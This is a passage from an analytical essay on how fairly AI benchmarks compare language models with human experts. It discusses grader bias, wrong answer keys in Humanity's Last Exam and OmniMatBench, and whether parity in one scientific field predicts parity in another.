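The contest is a fairer comparison than a public test, but it doesn't measure contamination, because a model may also do badly when a task is hard. Perrett and colleagues also cite a test designed to avoid contamination, on which leading models answered 10% of the questions and experts 90%, but such tests are often harder in other respects too. To isolate the effect of contamination, testers would need old and new questions of matched difficulty.

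### Automated graders

An automated grader can favour models if it rewards the way they write. Liu and colleagues do not report a separate check of how well OmniMatBench's grader marked the two students' answers. If the grader scored the students' F1 0.05 too low, perhaps because their answers were shorter, that would account for more than half of Claude Opus 4.7's lead of 0.09.

Graders also make mistakes on simple tasks. In the Toronto study, GPT-4 only had to check whether the option a model chose matched the correct one. In over 200 manual checks, it was right more than 95% of the time. A 4% error rate could move a score by up to four percentage points, which is as large as many of the reported gaps between models and people.

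Humanity's Last Exam uses a small OpenAI model, o3-mini, as its grader. The grader is instructed to check only whether an answer matches the key, not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. This makes the marking more consistent, but also means a correct answer is marked wrong whenever the key is incorrect.

A model's score can depend as much on the grading criteria as on the grader's accuracy. One OmniMatBench question gives the strength and stiffness of a material for a flexible hinge, so the solver only has to look up the matching material, polyethylene, on a chart of those two properties. The model chose polyethylene, but first worked through a formula for the best possible hinge material. Under the rubric, the question is not about finding the best material, so the model lost credit. It would have received full marks if only the final answer had been graded.

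Specialists can check for bias by marking a sample of human and model answers without knowing who wrote them, as the raters in the perovskite study did. The testers should then report the grader's errors separately for people and models.

### Questions that earlier models failed

Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question only if leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, failed it. More than 70,000 logged attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers and organisers then chose the final 2,500. On the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. The scores are above zero mainly because a model may fail a question once and get it right the next time.

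As on MatCha, selection of this kind favours people. Suppose a model and an expert can each answer 70% of a large set of questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the testers keep only the questions the model failed, it will score close to zero on them, while the expert will still score about 70%. The test will show a gap of nearly 70 percentage points, even though the two did equally well on the full set. GPQA Diamond's filter also favoured the original experts.

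The effect is weaker for later models, which fail on different questions. GPT-5, for example, scored 25.3% on Humanity's Last Exam. The safest comparison uses models and people who had no part in choosing the questions.

Keeping only the questions that models get wrong also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer in the key, and that the models can solve 80% of the other 9,500. The filter removes 7,600 sound questions and keeps 1,900. But it keeps nearly all of the 500 faulty ones, because a model's correct answer to them is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

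### Wrong answer keys

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature, used human experts and its own tools to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the questions, with a margin of error of 3.7 points, had answers that were incorrect or misleading according to published research.

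For one question, the answer key gave oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only about five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases don't include it.

Reviewers had little chance to catch such errors. According to an early version of the makers' article, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

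The makers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They estimate a rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam, after two rounds of checks on 200 questions each. They also argue that one reviewer is not enough, because in several cases a reviewer confirmed the answer from an old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. If a single objection were enough to count an answer as disputed, the 18% would rise to 25%.

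That is close to FutureHouse's 29%, so much of the disagreement is about how to settle disputes. Letting writers defend their questions can save a sound one, especially if it draws on their own laboratory work. But the writers also had an interest in the outcome, since the best questions won $5,000 each and any accepted question could earn its writer co-authorship of the article. If the disputed keys are wrong, a perfect solver would score only about 85%, even using the lowest estimate.

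Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through the entire exam. They found 668 questions sound as they stood, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. This does not mean that almost half of the keys were wrong, because in some of the revised questions only the explanation needed correcting. They then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. The last two columns cover only the questions in which they changed the wording or the answer:

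| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The faulty questions lowered every model's score by roughly 8 to 12 points but barely affected the ranking. A comparison between models can therefore be reliable even when many answer keys are wrong. The same may not be true of a comparison with people, because Zhai and colleagues did not test any people.

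Wrong answer keys also made models look more overconfident than they were, because confident correct answers were marked wrong. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the revision. Scores on these questions rose most in physics and in biology and medicine, so wrong keys can also distort comparisons between fields.

The revised scores may be slightly too high. The team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and used leading models to check answers and suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but the new answer key may still favour answers that models tend to give. A better safeguard is to have several specialists solve each question before they see the key.

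### The weight of a foam sheet

One of OmniMatBench's published error cases shows how a faulty key and strict marking can combine. The question describes a sheet of polyurethane foam measuring 200 mm by 200 mm by 1 cm. Solid polyurethane, with a density of 0.9 g/cm³, takes up 4% of the volume, and the rest is pores. The solver has to give three numbers, rounded to three decimal places:

| Quantity | Answer key | GPT-5.5 |
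|---|---|---|
| Porosity | 0.96 | 0.960 |
| Apparent density | 0.036 | 0.037 |
| Weight | 0.032 | 14.899 |

The calculation is short:

- porosity = 1 − 0.04 = 0.96
- apparent density = 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036 g/cm³
- volume = 20 × 20 × 1 = 400 cm³
- weight = 400 × 0.036 = 14.4 g

GPT-5.5 also counted the air in the pores (density 0.0013 g/cm³), which raised the apparent density to 0.03725 g/cm³ and the weight to 14.899 g.

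The answer key gives the sheet's weight as 0.032, which does not match 14.4 g in any metric unit. The sheet weighs 0.014 kg, or 0.141 newtons if weight means force. A pound is 453.6 g, and 14.4 / 453.6 = 0.0317, which rounds to 0.032. The key must therefore be in pounds, a unit the printed question does not specify.

Strict marking counts both the density and the weight as wrong. Liu and colleagues classify the case as a formula error because GPT-5.5 included the air. That explains the density error, but the weight would still have been marked wrong if the model had left out the air, because 14.4 doesn't match 0.032 either.

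A materials scientist would conclude that GPT-5.5 understood the problem but made one small mistake, which was to count the air in the open pores as part of the weight. This adds only 3.5%, which would fall within MatSciBench's 5% tolerance, but a scale would not register that air because the surrounding air supports it. The scientist would also ask the test makers to correct the key.

A missing unit like this one lowers human and model scores equally if both answer in grams. But a faulty key changes the gap between their scores when people and models give different answers. FutureHouse found a possible example in the exam's question on how long a pharmacist may keep an opened single-dose ampoule. The key gave the answer as one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert concluded from the US standard that the pharmacist must use it immediately. AI research tools often gave the key's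 answer, apparently because of a misleading set of slides online. If FutureHouse is right, a pharmacist who knew the standard would lose the mark, and a model that relied on the slides would gain it.

Suppose the answer key for a 100-question test is wrong in this way on ten questions. The experts answer 82 questions correctly, including those ten, while the model answers 63 correctly and gives the key's wrong answers on the ten. The experts score 72 and the model 73, so the faulty key makes them look about equal. A faulty key can also hide real parity. If both answer 73 questions correctly, but the experts give the key's wrong answers on the ten and the model answers those ten correctly, the experts score 83 and the model 63.

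## Does parity in one field predict parity in another?

A model's scores in one subject largely predict its scores in others. Parity with experts carries over less reliably, because it also depends on how well the experts do in each field. People often assume that parity will carry over because nobody can test every model against specialists in every subfield.

### What a result in one field fixes

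For a field f, the gap is:

- gap(f) = model's score in f − human score in f

The model has parity in f if the gap is smaller, in either direction, than the margin chosen in advance. A test in f measures the gap there and nowhere else. Moving to a second field, g, changes the gap by:

- gap(g) − gap(f) = change in the model's score − change in the human score

Parity therefore carries over only if both scores rise or fall by about the same amount. On three tests with human scores, they did not:

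| Test and change of subject or task | Model (%) | People (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciPredict, physics to chemistry (Gemini 3 Pro) | 26.0 → 26.1 | 26.0 → 8.8 | 0.0 → +17.3 |
| MatCha, naming techniques to inferring properties (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 86.3 → 62.6 | 90.3 → 88.6 | −4.0 → −26.0 |
| PhysElite, mechanics to optics (Grok-4.2) | 34.0 → 25.4 | 47.6 → 57.3 | −13.6 → −31.9 |

On SciPredict, only the experts' score changed much, while on MatCha only the model's did. On PhysElite, the two scores moved in opposite directions. SciPredict's chemistry experts were loosely matched to their questions, which probably explains part of the change in the experts' score, but the same problem could arise in any new field.

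### Scores do carry over between subjects

The largest body of evidence comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 of its questions in 56 subjects. They calculated the correlation between the models' scores for each pair of subjects. The median was 0.916, and even the lowest was 0.489.

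The ranking of models by general ability, estimated from all the subjects, agreed almost perfectly with their ranking in college biology (a rank correlation of 0.997) and closely with their rankings in college chemistry (0.964) and college physics (0.928). College mathematics was the main exception, at 0.442.

These models are less varied than one would expect from their number. About 98% are versions that members of the public made from a small set of base models, and half have around seven billion parameters. Models built from the same base are likely to share strengths and weaknesses.

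Among newer and larger models, those that score well on one benchmark also tend to score well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compares scores on 12 benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, from the July 2026 Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that take several steps with software. A model's average on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in its score on each of these four, but predictions from that average were still typically off by about half a standard deviation of the models' scores.

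*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single underlying factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The paper uses data from the same company, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

### What the tests measure

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. If a chemistry test and a law test rank models almost identically, both may mostly measure general skills, such as reading carefully or ruling out bad options.

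In the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined models' scores on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64 but fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size. Part of the correlation therefore arises because larger models do better on most tasks. Developers no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu looked at release dates instead and found that the main factor behind the scores closely tracks release date.

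Kearns also used weaker models to fit the relationship between scores on each task and scores on the other 18, then used it to predict the best models' scores. These predictions were much better than those based on model size alone, but their accuracy varied greatly between tasks. The squared error was about 0.08 for a task that involves reading a table and 5.9 for one about the order of events.

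Zhu applied two tests of construct validity to the work-like benchmarks, with different results. The first showed no sign that these benchmarks share an ability that the others do not measure. In the second, a model's profile across several factors predicted its score slightly better than a single average did, explaining 81% of the variation instead of 77%. The same profile also improved predictions for most of the other benchmarks. The scores reflect more than one ability, but these abilities do not closely match the benchmarks' names.

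Strong correlations between subjects make it easier to predict a model's score in a new subject, but they complicate the argument for transfer because they also weaken each test as evidence about its own subject. Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks, which Zhu cites, found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that they measure what they claim to measure.

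### Why correlated scores do not settle parity

Suppose three models take tests in two fields, and people score 60 in both:

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 30 |
| Model 3 | 70 | 40 |
| People | 60 | 60 |

Model 2 matches the experts in field A but is 30 points behind them in field B. Model 3 is 10 points ahead of the experts in field A and 20 points behind in field B. These gaps occur even though the correlation between the models' scores in the two fields is 1, the highest possible.

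If every model scored 30 points lower in one field, the correlation between fields would stay the same, but how the models compare with experts in that field would change. Zhu's analysis begins by rescaling all the benchmarks to the same average and spread. This is sensible for comparing models with each other, but it removes the differences in average score between benchmarks, which are needed to tell whether a model matches people.

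Models can match human experts in two fields even when their scores in those fields are weakly correlated. If experts scored 60 in both fields and every model scored between 58 and 62, every model would be within two points of the experts, even if the models' ranking in one field had nothing to do with their ranking in the other.

*Xpertbench* (2026), by a research team at the technology company ByteDance, provides a real example. It covers professional tasks in several fields, and an automated grader marks the answers against detailed rubrics. These are the scores of four models on a subset of 245 tasks:

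| Model | Finance | Law | Humanities and social sciences | Engineering and applied sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.3% | 65.5% | 83.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.7% | 64.8% | 80.6% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.2% | 56.9% | 76.2% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 53.9% | 69.0% | 37.3% |

The published results for all 14 models give a correlation of 0.85 between finance and engineering scores. But the models averaged 59% in finance and 37% in engineering, and engineering was the worst field for every one of them. The results include no human scores, so it is unclear whether models are further behind people in engineering or whether its tasks and rubrics are harder.

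Correlations between fields also shrink when the models are close in ability, as they are for anyone choosing among the leading ones. Among the five best models on XpertBench, the correlation between finance and engineering scores was −0.73, so those that did better in finance tended to do worse in engineering. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but some weakening is likely when the range of ability is narrow. If the models in the MMLU analysis had a quarter of their actual spread in ability, with the same scatter around the trend, the median correlation would fall from 0.916 to about 0.50.

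### A forecast for an untested materials subfield

OmniMatBench, the test with 19 materials subfields, makes it possible to put numbers on the uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.7's scores in the 19 subfields have a mean of 0.372 and a standard deviation of 0.100. If a twentieth subfield is a random draw from the same population, a 95% prediction interval for Claude's score there is:

- mean ± t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/19)
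- 0.372 ± 2.10 × 0.100 × 1.026 = 0.372 ± 0.216

Here t is the multiplier for a 95% interval based on 19 values, and the square root allows for uncertainty in the mean. The interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.59, which includes 0.311, the average score of the two PhD students who provided the human reference. Claude would have roughly a 70% chance of scoring above 0.311, which is consistent with its having done so in 14 of the 19 subfields.

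An untested subfield probably differs systematically from the 19 tested ones, because Liu and colleagues built the test from teaching material, which exists only for established subjects. It is likely to be newer or narrower, and Claude scored lower on specialised topics than on fundamentals. Some of the 19 also overlap, such as composites and the moulding of composites, so they provide less information than 19 unrelated subfields would. For both reasons, the interval understates the uncertainty.

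The forecast also covers only Claude's score, and parity depends on the gap. Liu and colleagues did not publish human scores by subfield, so the figure of 0.311 may be far too high or too low for any one of them. Suppose that human scores average 0.311 and vary between subfields as much as Claude's do. The forecast for the gap then depends on whether people and Claude find the same subfields hard:

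| Correlation between Claude's and people's scores across subfields | 95% prediction interval for the gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.24 to 0.37 |
| 0.8 | −0.08 to 0.20 |

Even the second interval includes both a clear deficit and a large lead. It also leaves out the uncertainty in the human average, which comes from two people.

### The same models on research problems

Exam-style questions may exaggerate how similar fields are, because they test every field in the same format. *Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 12 problems that were closer to research. The problems covered particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience, and the models had to solve them by writing and running code. One problem was to pick out a particular type of exploding star from its changing brightness, and another was to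 work out brain activity from the delayed changes in blood flow that a scanner records. The models had up to an hour per attempt and no internet access.

Each problem has an expert reference score, which the researchers obtained by reproducing a published method. This score isn't a human baseline in the usual sense, because nobody took the test under the models' conditions. The scientists who devised the published methods presumably needed far more than an hour.

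On seven of the 12 problems, at least one model's average over three attempts beat the reference:

| Field | Problems | Reference beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 3 | 3 |
| Particle physics | 4 | 3 |
| Neuroscience | 5 | 1 |

Taking the best of eight models on each problem overstates how well any single model does. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each came first on five of the twelve problems, and GLM 5.2 on the other two. Twelve problems is also a very small sample. If it were drawn at random from similar problems, the share on which some model beats the reference could be anywhere between 28% and 85%.

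Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average of any model in both astrophysics (0.84) and neuroscience (0.32). The references averaged 0.69 and 0.56, so Gemini was about 0.15 ahead in astrophysics but about 0.24 behind in neuroscience. Harder problems alone don't explain Gemini's lower neuroscience score, because the reference average fell much less. But across all models, 88 of the 288 runs scored zero, and it is unclear how many of those runs failed to submit usable results rather than doing bad science.

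The kind of problem may explain the models' results better than the field does. The models succeeded at tasks such as recognising particles and stars from large datasets. They fell short when they had to state a reliable range of uncertainty, predict how a simulated brain responds to an intervention, or recover hidden quantities in a brain model.

*NatureBench* (2026) tested models on 90 computing tasks from papers in *Nature*'s sister journals. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model tested, clearly beat the published result on 17.8% of the tasks and matched it on 47.8%. Across the models whose methods the researchers analysed, 45.5% of the valid successes came from turning the scientific task into a familiar prediction problem. The most common cause of failure was choosing the wrong method. Success is therefore most likely to carry over to fields whose tasks can be turned into familiar prediction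 problems.

### From questions to projects

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025), Song, Lu and colleagues tested whether good answers lead to good research within the same field. They split real research projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics into 43 kinds of task, such as predicting the product of a reaction, and collected 1,125 questions about these tasks.

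The best model in each field scored 75% in materials science, 71% in biology, and 60% in both chemistry and physics. GPT-5's score of 86% on GPQA Diamond would have been a poor predictor of its results here. Scores varied much more within a field than between fields. In chemistry, GPT-5 scored 85% on retrosynthesis (working backwards from a molecule to ingredients that could make it) but 23% on working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance data. The second score is based on only 31 questions, but the 62-point gap is far too large to be chance.

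Song and colleagues then tested several models on eight projects. A model proposed candidates, such as molecules or equations, a program scored them, and the model used the results to propose better ones. A model's score on the questions only partly predicted how well it did on the projects.

The models had done poorly on questions about complexes of metal atoms and surrounding molecules. But three of them needed fewer than 100 suggestions to find the complex with the highest polarisability (how easily an electric field shifts its electrons) among 1.37 million candidates. In retrosynthesis, by contrast, models that had answered the questions well often proposed invalid molecules or reactions when they had to plan a whole synthesis route, and they did not beat traditional software. GPT-4o, the oldest language model in the comparison, was the best of them at planning routes.

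The result on metal complexes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test has only ten questions about their properties and eight on a related topic. Repeated scoring and selection also account for part of the result. But the retrosynthesis result is a reason not to assume that parity on questions extends to research. If a score on short questions does not carry over to a project on the same topic, it is unlikely to carry over reliably to projects in another field.

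### Why parity may not carry over

Some fields have more usable training data than others. Song and colleagues found that models helped most in projects with plentiful, well-organised public data. When a field's results stay inside companies or laboratory notebooks, models have less to learn from, but its specialists still learn from colleagues and their own experiments.

Trying a second model is a poor safeguard against the first one's mistakes. The four leading models that Song and colleagues compared tended to have the same strengths and weaknesses across tasks, and they often gave the same wrong answer to the hardest questions. The researchers suspect the cause is similar training data. On OmniMatBench, the correlation between the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro across the 19 subfields works out at 0.95, though some of this agreement may be because certain subfields have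 harder questions.

Fields also differ in how much of their evidence is visual. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a single number predicts most benchmark scores well, but cites an analysis that found a second pattern, common in Claude models, of strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. A model with that profile could match experts in a field that works with text and code but fall behind them in one that works with micrographs. Knowledge that people pass on by demonstration, such as how a good weld looks and sounds, may be missing from the training data altogether.

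The quality of the answer key can also vary by field. In Xie and colleagues' analysis, about a fifth of the MMLU questions did not distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Models answered 17% of these correctly, less than the 25% expected from guessing. Likely causes include wrong or ambiguous keys and tempting wrong options. Such questions were especially common in several subjects, including virology and college chemistry. In a disputed specialty, such as the study of copper-based superconductors, the most important questions may have no fair answer key.

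The same model is compared with a different group of experts in each field, so it could reach parity in one field and not in another even if it were equally good at both.

### The case that transfer is becoming easier

New general models often improve on older ones in many fields at once. On OmniMatBench, Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 0.14 and 0.36 higher than the older GPT-4o in all 19 subfields. A human specialist would have to retrain for years to improve in so many areas.

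Human scores on a fixed test stay roughly constant, so if models keep improving in every subfield, they will eventually lead even in their weak ones. By the forecast above, a model that scored 0.16 higher than Claude Opus 4.7 in every subfield would have a prediction interval entirely above 0.311. The average gain from GPT-4o to Claude was 0.23, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since that comparison.

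A lead carries over to new fields more easily than parity does, because parity requires a gap near zero and a lead can be any size. Suppose a model's gap with people varies between fields with a standard deviation of 14 points. If the average gap is zero, there is about a 28% chance that the gap in a new field is within 5 points. If the model leads by 30 points on average, there is about a 98% chance that it is ahead in a new field. As models improve, it becomes safer to predict that they will beat the people tested, even though strict parity becomes rarer.

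This argument depends on models improving across fields, which they don't always do. On XpertBench, GPT-5.4 scored 13 points higher than GPT-5.2 in finance but three points lower in engineering. Song and colleagues found that GPT-5 did clearly worse than its predecessor o3 on eight of the 43 kinds of task, although it was slightly better overall. The gains on OmniMatBench didn't make scores more even across subfields either. The standard deviation was 0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.10 for Claude.

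The argument that parity in one field predicts parity in another is strongest for written questions with settled answers, where models already have large leads over experts in several fields. It is weaker for images, research projects and specialties with little public data.

### A small check in a new field

A laboratory that wants to use a model in an untested subfield could reasonably start by testing it on about 100 new questions; it does not need thousands. Specialists should write the questions from unpublished or very recent work and match them to the laboratory's own tasks. For example, if half the laboratory's work is reading diffraction plots, half the questions should involve reading them.

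The human baseline has to come from people in that subfield. Five specialists could answer 20 questions each, using their normal tools, before seeing the answer key. At the rate GPQA's experts earned, and half an hour per question, this would cost about $5,000, plus the cost of writing the questions. Their answers would also help find mistakes in the key. But the testers should correct or remove a question only when they can show that it is faulty. Correcting or removing questions just because the specialists got them wrong would inflate the human score.

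If both sides score around 50% and the specialists' true abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points, the uncertainty in the gap is:

- 1.96 × √(5² + 5² + 4.5²) = 16 points either way

The three terms are the standard errors from the model's answers, the specialists' answers, and the choice of only five people. A check of this size could detect a deficit as large as the 26 points on MatCha, but establishing parity within 5 points would take far more questions and people.

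Two additions would make the check more useful. The first is to run the same model with the same settings on an established test in a neighbouring field. An unexpectedly low score there would suggest a fault in the set-up, such as a formatting problem. The second is a few complete tasks, such as planning a synthesis or interpreting a full set of measurements, with a specialist marking the model's work and a colleague's without knowing which is which.

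If the laboratory keeps the questions private, it can reuse the specialists' answers whenever a new model comes out, so each later comparison will require little more than running the model and marking its answers.
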